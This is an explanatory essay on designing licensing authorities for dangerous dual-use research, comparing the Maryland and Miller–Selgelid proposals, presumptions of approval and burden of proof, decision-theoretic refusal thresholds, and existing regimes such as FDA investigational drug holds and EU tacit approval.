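# How to design a licensing authority for dangerous research: presumption of approval, public criteria and independence from government

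## What would a licensing authority for dangerous research do?

Under a licensing authority for dangerous research, some scientific work would be illegal without an official licence. Governments already license pilots, doctors and nuclear reactors in this way. Licence holders usually have to meet conditions, and can lose the licence for breaking them. Dangerous research means research that could cause large-scale harm, whether by accident, through misuse of the results, or because the researchers lose control of what they have made.

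Much of the thinking about such authorities comes from biology, where the standard example is a mousepox experiment. In 2001 Australian scientists were trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. They spliced a single gene into a mild mousepox virus and got a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that the technique was already in standard textbooks and might produce a similar strain of smallpox. Research whose results can serve both good and harmful ends is called dual-use research.

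### One application from start to finish

Canada already licenses work on pathogens under the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (Government of Canada, 2009). *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) proposes a much stricter system and even includes the questionnaires. It came from a University of Maryland group, led by the arms-control expert John Steinbruner, that began work on the problem in 2001. This section follows an application through both systems, from a virologist who wants to know which mutations would make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

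A licensing authority starts with a trigger, the written description of the work that needs a licence. The Government of Canada bases its trigger on the material. With some exceptions, nobody may knowingly work with a human pathogen of risk group 2 or above (group 4 is the most dangerous) without a licence from the Minister. The Maryland trigger depends on both the material and what the researcher plans to do to it. Work to make a virus more transmissible goes to a national authority if the virus is on the US government's control lists, and otherwise to a local committee. Work with an eradicated virus, or to build a vaccine-resistant version of a listed one, goes to an international body. The Maryland group looks at techniques as well as lists because a list cannot name a pathogen that does not exist yet. Lists can also omit known pathogens, as the US one did with the 1918 influenza strain,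 which killed at least 20 million people and was not added until October 2005.

The next step is the application, which in Canada goes to the Minister. Research applicants must attach a plan for managing safety and security risks. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* explains what that plan must contain. The Maryland questionnaire asks for more: the project's purpose, techniques and expected benefits, its likely effect on the virus's virulence, and whether another route would produce the same information.

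Our virologist would then present the project in person to a national review committee of up to 20 people, including scientists, security experts and others such as ethicists. The committee would have 60 days to decide. Steinbruner and colleagues give it a list of questions under six headings. For example, does the agent exist in nature, or would natural processes be expected to produce it? Are there real obstacles to somebody using the results to make a worse pathogen? A proposal that gets enough "no" answers under a heading is rated low on that heading. Steinbruner and colleagues offer no formula for turning the six ratings into a decision, and they doubt that any general guideline could do so.

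A licensing authority can require changes or set conditions, as well as approve or refuse a project outright. A local committee in the Maryland scheme can approve the project, demand a redesign, recommend a more secure laboratory, or refer the case to the national authority. In rare cases, the Maryland reviewers could also restrict who can read the results. Canada's Minister can attach to a licence any conditions that seem appropriate to protect public health and safety, and must give written reasons for a refusal.

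After approval, the authority has to check that the work matches the permit. In the Maryland group's system, inspectors could read laboratory notebooks, interview staff and take samples at the most dangerous projects. According to the Government of Canada's *Licensing program*, licences last at most five years for risk group 2, three for group 3 and one for group 4, and the Act allows a licence to be varied, suspended or revoked sooner. On appeals, the Maryland group thought that applicants in the United States would need to be able to challenge the international body's refusal in court, as a constitutional right. They expected judges to insist on fair procedure and not to review the science, but conceded that a national court that overturned an international ruling could cause trouble for the whole system.

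### People, places and projects

In this field, "licence" can mean any of three permissions. A personal licence certifies that the researcher has the training and a clean enough record. A facility licence certifies that the building can safely contain whatever is kept or studied there. A project licence certifies that the experiment is worth its risk. The UK has required all three for animal research since 1986. Steinbruner and colleagues report 13,700 active personal licences and 296 facility licences in 1999, with inspectors visiting each establishment about eleven times a year, usually unannounced.

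Canada's pathogen licence covers a facility and a class of pathogens, not a single experiment. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019) counted 986 licences, including 916 for risk group 2 and only two for risk group 4. It also counted 439 personal security clearances.

The case for licensing people rests on an analogy with other professions. Kahn (2009), in *Licensing life science researchers*, observed that American pilots, nurses and even cosmetologists need a licence while people who handle deadly pathogens do not, and suggested grading licences by the laboratory's containment level. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall objected that this would add paperwork to an already overregulated system, and that there was no evidence it would stop a malicious researcher. Kahn partly agrees, since pilot licences did not prevent the attacks of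 11 September 2001 and licensing seems better suited to guarding against incompetence than malice.

Neither a personal nor a facility licence would have prevented the mousepox result, because the danger lay in what the experiment revealed, not in the scientists' competence or the building's safety. Only a project review assesses what an experiment might reveal, and even that might have missed the danger, because the scientists did not expect what they found. Under the Maryland scheme, a researcher whose results turn out more dangerous than the approved category must work out with the national or international body how to handle them.

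### Funding conditions, notification and bans

Three other instruments look like licences and work differently.

A funding condition binds only those who take the funder's money. The classic example is the US guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together in the laboratory), issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. As of 2007, they formally applied only to institutions that received NIH money for such work. A 2004 survey by the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, found scores of biotechnology companies with no biosafety committee registered with NIH, including some three dozen doing biodefence research for the US government, although many people had believed that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Under a licensing system, working without a licence is an offence whoever funds the research, not just grounds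 for losing funding.

Under a duty to notify, researchers must tell the authorities about their work before starting it but don't need approval. Steinbruner and colleagues describe British rules that required employers to notify the health authorities 30 days before first storing or using certain human pathogens, and to enclose a risk assessment. If officials do nothing after being notified, the work can go ahead, whereas work that needs a licence can't start until they grant one.

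Under a ban, researchers cannot apply for permission. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or possess biological agents except for protective or other peaceful purposes, but it does not restrict research itself. A regulator can later change a ban into a review process. The first NIH guidelines, in 1976, prohibited six types of experiment, but NIH later replaced the prohibitions with tiers of oversight.

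### Why act before the harm?

The ordinary way to discourage carelessness is to make people pay for the damage they do. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when that is enough. Let *x* be what a laboratory spends on care, *p(x)* the resulting probability of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A laboratory that must pay for all of *h* faces the same sum, so it chooses that level. But a laboratory that owns only *A*, which is much less than *h*, minimises *x + p(x)A* and spends too little. Suppose a $5 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $10 million to society, but only about $100,000 to a laboratory with $100 million to lose. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that it also makes people too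 ready to take up risky activities.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) weighed four factors in choosing between lawsuits and regulation. Two favour regulation when injurers can't pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued, which seems a real prospect if nobody can trace an outbreak to its source. The other two, knowledge and administrative cost, often favour liability, because the people running an activity may understand its risks better than a regulator does, and courts cost money only once harm has happened. The knowledge factor is a problem for licensing research, since the applicant may be the world's leading expert on the risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both together is generally better than using either alone.

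These arguments support regulation, but that could just as well be a safety code with fines for breaking it. The further reason to require a licence is that it lets somebody review the research before it starts. This matters because a pandemic cannot be undone, and a fine, like a damages award, can't recover more than the offender owns.

### Two proposals from 2007

The philosophers Miller and Selgelid wrote their paper as a 2006 report for the Australian Prime Minister's department. They compare five arrangements, ordered by how much each restricts the scientist.

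| Arrangement | Who decides whether a university experiment may go ahead | Mandatory licensing | Who decides on publication | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomy of the individual scientist | The researcher | No | Researcher and editor | Against |
| 2. Institutional control | The university's biosafety committee | No | Researcher and editor | Against |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | The university's biosafety committee | Yes, by a body independent of government | Researcher and editor | Acceptable |
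| 4. Independent authority | The authority, after committees screen the easy cases | Yes, possibly by the same authority | The authority | Acceptable |
| 5. Governmental control | Government | Yes, by government | Government | Against |

Miller and Selgelid argue against leaving the decision to the scientist, partly because scientists can act unethically and partly because they may lack the necessary information. On the first point, they cite the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials carried out unethical research on syphilis patients. On the second, the danger of the mousepox paper depended on whether terrorists could get hold of smallpox, and the details of that were classified, so the researchers and editors who decided to publish presumably could not have known how dangerous it was. Their careers also depended on publishing. The second arrangement adds committees and basic safety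 rules but no licensing or personnel checks, and Miller and Selgelid find nothing it does better than the third.

Full government control fails for the opposite reason. They argue that governments tend to overvalue security and expand their own control, and may have an interest in dual-use research being done and kept secret. They add that the third and fourth arrangements provide most of the same security.

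Miller and Selgelid do not choose between those two models. The independent authority, made up of scientists, ethicists and security experts with high clearance, would fix the problems of ignorance and self-interest that a university committee still has. But it would cost more and reduce researchers' freedom. It could also deter them from important topics, because they would learn whether they could publish only after doing the work. Miller and Selgelid say somebody must first describe both models in detail. That is a reasonable place to stop, but it leaves the detailed design, which is the hard part, undone. Germany later faced a similar choice. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) describes an Ethics Council that wanted national legislation and two leading science bodies that preferred self-control through ethics committees.

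The Maryland group described a detailed model in which national authorities would license people for up to five years and facilities for up to ten. Independent reviewers would assess each project before it began, at the local, national or international level depending on the danger. The rules would bind universities, companies and government laboratories. An International Pathogens Research Authority, created by treaty, would sit at the top of the system and have jurisdiction over work that could put an appreciable fraction of humanity at risk. The precedent was smallpox research, where the World Health Organization (WHO) already approved every experiment with the live virus at the only two authorised sites.

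Steinbruner and colleagues searched American journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005 and found 310 facilities and 2,574 researchers whose work would have needed review under this system. That work accounted for less than 1 per cent of US publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. More than four-fifths of the researchers would have dealt only with a local committee, and 185 would have fallen under the international body alone. The count covers only published work, so it leaves out secret and commercial research, which receives the least outside scrutiny.

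Scientists did not welcome the idea. Brickley, in *Science police needed?*, reported that Steinbruner was used to a strong negative reaction when he presented it. The World Health Organization's *Responsible Life Sciences Research for Global Health Security* (2010) included a summary of the scheme as an annex, but WHO did not take on the role. *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, a comparison of American and Australian oversight, attributes this to a lack of both resources and will. Only the national layer remains practical, and the two proposals differ on its independence from government. The Maryland national authority is a government body, which could sit inside an existing agency such as NIH. Miller and Selgelid propose an independent authority that government, other things being equal, cannot overrule.

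### Two errors and three questions

A licensing authority will sometimes approve a project that turns out to be dangerous and sometimes refuse one that was safe. With a given amount of evidence, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Approving a dangerous project could lead to an epidemic. The harm from refusing a safe one is harder to see, because nobody can point to the vaccine it would have produced, but the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, gives some idea of it. Thirteen researchers urged the US government not to put the new virus on its control list because they feared that the security rules would slow work on drugs and vaccines. The government kept it off the list, and as Kahn tells it, scientists could then send specimens across borders in a way they probably could not have otherwise.

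How an authority strikes that balance depends a good deal on the answers to three questions, which Miller and Selgelid raise but do not settle. The first is whether applicants start with a presumption of approval, so that the authority only weeds out those who plainly cannot work safely. The second is whether the criteria are objective and public. The third is whether the authority's decisions bind the government or a minister can override them. Miller and Selgelid worry that an authority could, in principle, license only government research centres, and so close a field to everyone else without a vote in the legislature.

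## Should applicants be presumed eligible for a licence?

A presumption of approval requires the authority to grant the licence unless somebody shows a ground for refusal. It combines three choices, which a law can make separately because each matters in a different situation. The virologist's application again serves as an example.

Suppose reviewers study a virologist's application for two months and still can't tell whether the work is safe. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. She gets the licence if the authority has to show that the work is unsafe, but is refused if she has to show that it is safe.

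Suppose the evidence clearly shows that an applicant meets every condition in the law. She may then have an entitlement, which is a right to the licence. Or the authority may have discretion to refuse her anyway, perhaps because its members think the country already has enough of this research.

Finally, the deadline may pass without anyone opening the applicant's file. Under tacit approval, she can then start work. Under the opposite rule, silence counts as a refusal, which she can at least appeal. If the law has no rule for missed deadlines, she has to keep waiting. The European Union's 2006 directive on services makes tacit approval the default for service businesses, but lets governments depart from it for overriding reasons of public interest.

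A law can combine these choices in any way. It could make the applicant prove that the work is safe, entitle her to the licence once she has proved it, and treat the authority's silence as a refusal. Another law could make the authority prove danger and still let it refuse on grounds of public interest. The *Salzburger Sammlungsgesetz 1969* (JUSLINE, 1969), an Austrian provincial law on charity collections, goes against the applicant on both burden and entitlement. The applicant must show that the need for the collection is plausible, the authority decides at its free discretion, and nobody is entitled to a permit.

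### "Shall issue" and "may issue"

The best-known terms for whether applicants are entitled to a licence come from American gun law. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court counted 43 "shall-issue" states, where officials had to give a licence to carry a concealed handgun to anyone who met threshold requirements. Six states and the District of Columbia had "may-issue" laws, which let officials refuse people who met the written criteria, usually because they had not shown a good enough reason or seemed unsuitable.

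New York required applicants for an unrestricted licence to carry a handgun to show "proper cause", which no statute defined. State courts took it to mean a special need for self-protection, distinct from the general community's, and living in a high-crime area was not enough. Robert Nash applied in 2014 without claiming any particular danger and got a licence for hunting and target shooting only. Two years later he cited a string of robberies in his neighbourhood and asked a licensing officer to remove the restriction, but the officer refused. A challenge under state law would probably have failed, because New York courts upheld any refusal that had a rational basis in the record. The US Supreme Court later struck down the proper-cause requirement.

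Applicants in a shall-issue state are entitled to a licence if they meet the requirements, but they may have to prove that they do. *NYSRPA v. Bruen*, a commentary by Smith that favours the ruling, quotes the Court's observation that these states often require a background check or a safety course. Officials there must apply "narrow, objective, and definite standards" rather than use their own judgment.

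In *Bruen*, the US Supreme Court held that the government had to justify the licensing law itself, by showing that it fitted the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. This burden is separate from the applicant's and follows from the Second Amendment right to bear arms. An American researcher could demand a comparable justification only if the Constitution protects experiments in something like the way it protects guns or speech, which *Bruen* did not decide.

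### Bans for checking and bans for suppressing

German administrative lawyers start with the purpose of the ban. Two statutes can use the same words to forbid an activity without a permit, but for quite different reasons.

A preventive ban with reservation of permission (*präventives Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*) exists only so that officials can check an activity before it begins. For example, the legislature doesn't object to people building houses but wants the plans checked first, so a builder is entitled to a permit if the plans break no rule. A repressive ban with reservation of exemption (*repressives Verbot mit Befreiungsvorbehalt*) exists to suppress an activity that the legislature generally disapproves of. Officials can make exceptions for unusual cases, normally at their discretion. Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, applied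 the doctrine to pollution permits.

Legislators drafting a law on dangerous research have to decide whether they want the work to go ahead once somebody has checked it, which calls for a preventive ban, or would rather it did not happen, which calls for a repressive one. Most vaccine research belongs under a preventive ban, while making smallpox resistant to the vaccine presumably belongs under a repressive one. A single statute could contain both.

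Vogler (2000), in *Der Genehmigungsanspruch*, asks whether a citizen's claim to a permit is legally secure before the permit is issued, or whether it can be lost if the facts or the law change in the meantime. The question could easily arise in virology, where one journal article can change the accepted view of a virus while an application is pending.

### When should the authority refuse?

Which way the presumption should go depends on the odds and the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a project is dangerous, *H* the harm to expect from approving a dangerous project, and *B* the benefit of a safe one. If the authority refuses, it gains nothing and loses nothing. If it approves, it can expect to gain (1 − *p*) × *B* and to lose *p* × *H*. So it should refuse when

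*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

or, rearranged, when *H*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is just the odds that the project is safe. If the odds are 99 to 1, the authority should refuse only if the harm is more than 99 times the benefit.

This is enough to show what a presumption does, but it assumes that a dangerous project has no benefits and that nobody abroad will do the experiment anyway. It also gives the authority only two options, when a licence with conditions might remove most of the risk with little burden.

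Say the authority gets 200 applications, of which 2 are dangerous, and its review flags 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average the numbers come out like this:

| Applications | Dangerous | Safe | Odds that a project is safe | Refuse if *H* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before review | 2 | 198 | 99 to 1 | 99 × *B* |
| Flagged | 1.8 | 19.8 | 11 to 1 | 11 × *B* |
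| Not flagged | 0.2 | 178.2 | 891 to 1 | 891 × *B* |

Eleven out of every twelve flagged projects are safe, because safe projects are so much more common than dangerous ones. If *H* is less than 11 times *B*, the authority should approve even flagged projects. If *H* is more than 891 times *B*, it should refuse every project. The review is a waste of time in both cases, because it doesn't change the decision. Between those two figures, the authority should refuse flagged projects and approve the rest.

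A presumption still matters in that middle range when the review is inconclusive. The odds are then still 99 to 1, as they were at the start, so the authority should carry the burden of proof if *H* is less than 99 times *B*, and the applicant should if *H* is more. The German distinction fits this quite well, since a preventive ban makes sense for research below that threshold and a repressive ban for research far above it.

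Research on H5N1 bird flu gives some idea of what *H* and *B* might be in practice. In 2011 two teams created strains that spread through the air between ferrets. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, estimate that a pandemic of airborne H5N1 would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people if it were as deadly as ordinary H5N1. The laboratory strains were less deadly than that, at least in ferrets. If we take the low figure and suppose that one approved dangerous project in a hundred starts a pandemic, *H* is 200,000 deaths, and an unflagged project is worth approving only if it would save more than about 224 lives. If every dangerous project started a pandemic, an unflagged project would have to save about 22,000. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how often dangerous projects would start a pandemic, which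 nobody knows.

Better review makes the presumption matter less. If reviewers caught 99 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of safe ones, the thresholds would move from 11 and 891 to 1 and 9,801, and the authority could almost always follow their findings. If they caught 60 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of safe ones, the thresholds would narrow to 66 and about 149. Most research would fall outside them, so the authority would approve or refuse whole fields regardless of what the reviewers found.

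The upper threshold depends mainly on how many dangerous projects the review misses. Halving that share, from 10 per cent to 5, would double the threshold to 1,782, while eliminating false alarms would raise it only to 990. An authority that wants to approve any very harmful research at all therefore needs reviewers who rarely miss a dangerous project. False alarms have more effect on the lower threshold. Halving them would cut it from 11 to 5.5, while catching every dangerous project would cut it only to 9.9.

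### Blame, and the projects nobody proposes

The main argument for presuming approval is that regulators left to themselves will refuse too much. Evans and colleagues make this argument about restrictions on what scientists communicate, but the reasoning also applies to licensing experiments. If an approved project causes an outbreak, the public will blame the regulator who approved it, but nobody misses the vaccine that a refused project would have produced. Even when research pays off, the benefit usually comes much later, and people don't thank the agency that allowed it. So Evans and colleagues expect regulators to overestimate harms, underestimate benefits and regulate too much.

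Under the decision rule, an official who gave lost benefits only a tenth of their real weight would refuse unflagged projects once *H* passed 89 times *B*, when the correct threshold is 891 times. A presumption of approval works against this bias because the official has to find a ground for each refusal.

Visible accidents sway legislatures too. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, although the accident had not made German reactors more dangerous. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that lawmakers were entitled to do this even without new findings about the danger, and the faster exit may well have been good policy.

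The record in dual-use research so far points the other way, and Evans and colleagues concede that governments have not been heavy-handed. In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, voted unanimously that a paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus should be published. In 2011 it recommended cutting key methods from the two H5N1 papers, but it changed its mind the following year. Evans and colleagues reply that relying on this restraint would be complacent, and that safeguards should come before anybody abuses the power. That is fair, but their prediction about regulators remains untested. The board could only advise, so it risked less blame than a licensing authority would. NIH coordinated the board, could shape its membership and also funded research like the H5N1 studies, so the board probably faced some pressure to approve.

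The other argument for the presumption is that researchers who can't tell how a regulator will judge a project may drop it, even if it is safe. In the worked example, the review wrongly flags about 20 safe projects. If uncertainty kept a quarter of the researchers with safe projects from applying, science would lose about 50 projects, none of which would appear in the authority's statistics.

An entitlement should help here, provided the conditions are clear enough for researchers to check their own projects against them. Evans and colleagues are less hopeful about two other ways of favouring the researcher. Regulators could give scientific freedom extra weight when they balance benefits against drawbacks, but researchers still couldn't predict the result if the weighing were left to the regulators' discretion. Or the law could let research proceed until regulators have compelling evidence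 against it. Evans and colleagues think this would only delay the deterrent effect, since a scientist could spend years on a project knowing that such evidence might turn up at any point.

Their doubt applies less to licensing than to censorship. A licensing decision comes before the work, so a researcher who gets the benefit of the doubt knows it before hiring anyone. But she can rely on that decision only if the licence is hard to withdraw. If the authority can revoke it whenever new evidence appears, she faces much the same uncertainty as before, and an authority for dangerous research can hardly give up that power.

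### Irreversible harm, precaution and who knows more

The first argument against the presumption is that a refusal can usually be reversed, but an epidemic can't. If the authority turns the virologist down this year, she can apply again when there is a vaccine or a safer laboratory. Whenever people expect to learn more, waiting has a value that the decision rule leaves out. Evans and colleagues describe a case from 2014, when researchers found a new form of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin and agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. An existing antitoxin turned out to work, and the sequence was published in June 2015. That delay seems to have done little harm. A delay does much more harm if people are already dying of the disease and the project on hold would have produced the vaccine.

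The harm may also have no obvious upper limit. Evans and colleagues argue that if research could permanently harm humanity, for example by killing billions of people, censoring it would be justifiable in principle even if the censorship only partly worked. Taken to the limit, though, this reasoning would require the authority to refuse every application. If *H* is infinite, then *p* × *H* outweighs any benefit unless *p* is exactly zero, which nobody can prove.

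The German Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), where the owner of a nearby farm had challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type whose fuel cycle involves making and recycling plutonium. The Court held that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be. The decision rule has the same consequence, since for large *H* the highest acceptable *p* is roughly *B*/*H*. But the Court allowed officials to license a reactor even though nobody could absolutely exclude future damage. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, a page from the German environment ministry, quotes the test that a licence is possible only if the hazards can be "practically ruled out" in line with the state of science and technology, and all citizens have to bear whatever uncertainty remains.

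This looks like a workable middle position, with a burden on the applicant that is heavy but can be met. It may not transfer well to biology. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, while a virologist making a strain that has never existed has much less evidence for estimating the risk. The German Federal Constitutional Court could also point out that Kalkar was only a prototype, and that the legislature would not decide on industrial use until the 1990s at the earliest. With a virus that spreads between people, the prototype is already dangerous, because one infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic.

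Many people would appeal here to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows an authority to act on incomplete evidence but does not settle who carries the burden of proof. A stronger version puts the burden on the applicant, who gets no licence until she has shown that the work is safe. But refusing a licence can be dangerous too, as the researchers who wanted to keep SARS off the US control list understood. Applying the stronger version evenly would also require proof that refusing the drug research was safe.

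Much of what is sensible in precaution already follows from the decision rule. Suppose the reviewers' best guess is that a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, but they think there is a 1 in 10 chance that they have misunderstood the biology, in which case the real figure is 1 in 10. The average is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the best guess, and the threshold for refusal drops from 999 times *B* to about 91 times *B*. So an authority that takes account of its own uncertainty will refuse more often, without needing a separate precautionary principle.

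Applicants also tend to know more about their experiments than the reviewers do. If the authority must prove danger, an applicant has good reason to write as little as possible. Requiring applicants to prove safety gives people with safe projects good reason to explain them fully, because an application with too little detail will be refused. Applicants and their publishers also have interests of their own. Evans and colleagues quote the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, who said he would have published the 1918 flu paper even if the advisory board had voted against it.

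However, the state often knows more than the applicant about the risk of deliberate misuse, and a scientist can't rebut intelligence she is not allowed to read. It seems better to split the burden of proof by subject. The applicant would have to show that the laboratory can contain the virus and that the staff are competent, and the authority would have to produce evidence of any threat of misuse, if necessary only to reviewers with security clearance. This would still not deal with surprises like the mousepox result, which neither side can foresee.

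### A different presumption for each level of risk

One reply to both camps is that the authority can sort projects into tiers, presuming approval for the routine ones and refusal for the most dangerous. The Maryland group's scheme had such tiers, but used them mainly to decide who reviews a project.

The arithmetic supports the reply, up to a point. Suppose there are 2,000 applications, ten times as many as before, of which 20 are dangerous, and *H* is 50 times *B*. A quick sort by pathogen and technique puts 200 applications in an upper tier, including 18 of the dangerous ones, and the other 1,800 in a lower tier, including the remaining 2. The odds that a project is safe are about 10 to 1 in the upper tier and 899 to 1 in the lower. The threshold of 50 to 1 falls between these, so the burden of proof should be on applicants in the upper tier and on the authority in the lower.

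The authority could even stop reviewing the lower tier, because a flagged project there would still be about 100 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Compared with reviewing everybody and refusing all flagged projects, this would let through about 180 more safe projects and 1.8 more dangerous ones. If *H* is 50 times *B*, the extra benefit is worth twice the extra harm. At about 100 times *B*, the advantage disappears, and the authority should resume refusing flagged projects in the lower tier. Above 899 times *B*, it should presume against lower-tier applicants as well.

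Tiers work well if the worst projects reliably end up in the upper tier, or if those that end up in the lower tier by mistake are not too harmful, but neither is guaranteed. Projects have to be sorted before anybody has looked at them closely, so the sorting relies on crude signs such as which pathogen is involved. Evans and colleagues point out that avian influenza was on the US agriculture department's list of dangerous agents but not on the health department's. Horsepox was not on the health department's list either, and in 2017 scientists showed how to build that virus from its genetic sequence, which critics called a roadmap to making smallpox. The mousepox experiment, a contraceptive project with a mouse virus, would probably have gone into the lower tier too.

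If approval is nearly automatic in the lower tier, researchers will describe their projects so that they qualify for it. The authority could limit such gaming by requiring applicants to show that a project belongs in the lower tier before the burden of proof shifts to the authority itself. This should be easy for projects that do belong there. If the boundary between tiers is vague, though, uncertainty about the tier will put people off just as uncertainty about the licence did. Tacit approval makes sense only in the lower tier, where an application that nobody reviewed is very probably harmless.

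Evans and colleagues imagine confining the most dangerous gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, to a few laboratories or even one. An authority overseeing so few sites could check much of what applicants told it, so it would rely less on any presumption about their eligibility.

Some projects will change tier partway through, when a routine experiment gives an alarming result. The researcher got the licence under a presumption that no longer fits the work. The simplest remedy is for every lower-tier licence to require the researcher to stop work and report any such result, and to continue only after making the case that an upper-tier applicant must make at the start.

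## Where do existing licensing laws put the default?

Legislatures have already made these choices for several kinds of research, and they have chosen very differently. The laws below are ranked by their legal default, roughly from most to least favourable to the applicant. The ranking ignores how hard the conditions are to meet, so a law with demanding conditions can rank above one with easy ones.

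### US drug trials: approval after 30 days

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, the application goes into effect "Thirty days after FDA receives the IND, unless FDA notifies the sponsor" of a clinical hold. The sponsor is whoever takes responsibility for the trial, and a clinical hold is an order to delay or suspend it. If the FDA does not respond within the 30 days, the trial can start.

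The sponsor of an ordinary clinical trial has something close to an entitlement to run it, because the FDA can put a trial on hold only on a listed ground. Five grounds apply to a phase 1 trial, which is usually the first in humans. The broadest is an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to the participants. The FDA can also act if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that briefs them is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The fifth ground applies when a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women because they could have children. In later phases, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly cannot meet the trial's own objectives. It can cite the public interest as a general ground only for studies that lack an adequate, well-controlled design.

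The sponsor and the FDA share the burden of proof. The FDA can put a trial on hold simply because the sponsor sent too little information. But if the sponsor has sent everything the rules ask for and the risk is still unclear, the trial goes ahead unless the FDA can find that the risk is unreasonable and significant. This largely addresses the worry that applicants will write as little as possible when the authority has to prove danger.

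In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the 30-day review period. Clinical problems, such as missing safeguards for patients, contributed to 67 of the holds, the quality of the drug itself to 60 and animal toxicology to 39. Some holds involved more than one of these. Most of the problems were missing or inadequate paperwork. Only five of the 67 clinical holds concerned a known safety problem that the sponsor had failed to address, while seven applications lacked all or major parts of the section on manufacturing. But in about a third of the toxicology cases, animals had shown effects severe enough to rule out giving the drug to people. The FDA lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year, after a median of 111 days, so more than 95 per cent of all the applications became active within a year.

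Hold rates vary widely between products and years. At the FDA centre that reviews biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, the rate fell from 26 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 8.4 per cent by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official attributed the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and staff training. The FDA last amended the hold regulation in 2009, so the same rule applied throughout.

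A Wall Street Journal review of agency data gives a wider count, which presumably includes trials already under way. It found that the FDA halted trials 664 times a year on average from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year in the previous five years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Cell and gene therapies draw a disproportionate share of holds, and in a study reported by CGTLive (2024), their holds lasted 6.2 months on average.

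Once a hold is in place, silence from the FDA no longer counts as approval. The FDA has 30 days to answer a sponsor's complete response to its objections, but the sponsor must keep waiting if the FDA misses that deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* also requires written authorisation before the start of any trial that enrols people without their informed consent, as some emergency research does.

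In return for the 30-day rule, the FDA can stop a trial with very little formality. An official can impose a hold by telephone and take up to 30 days to send written reasons. When the agency revised its rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal, including a hearing. The FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the hold procedures suit a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide". FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 new applications to the drug centre in 2025, about 38 a week, each with its own 30-day deadline.

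That arrangement suits drug trials because the people at risk are mostly volunteers, early trials are small, and the FDA can suspend a trial when something goes wrong. Suspending research would do much less good after a virus had left the laboratory.

### Tacit approval in the European Union

On paper, the EU's Services Directive goes further than the American rule. Under article 13(4), if the authority does not respond in time, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted to the provider". Article 10(5) also requires the authority to grant the authorisation as soon as it has established that the applicant meets the conditions. But the response period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, and the authority can extend it once.

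For dangerous research, the exceptions matter more than the rule. The directive does not cover health care. It probably does not cover publicly funded science either, because it applies only to services normally provided for payment. Where it does apply, its public-interest exception is broad and includes the legitimate interests of third parties. Under Spain's general law on administrative procedure, for example, silence usually counts as approval, but it counts as refusal if the activity could damage the environment. In Germany, silence counts as approval only where a specific statute provides for it.

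EU law rules out tacit approval for some hazards. In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium because its regional rules allowed tacit permits in areas covered by EU directives on waste, water pollution and environmental assessment. The Court held that those directives require authorities to examine every application individually, which may not happen when an authority grants a permit by letting a deadline pass.

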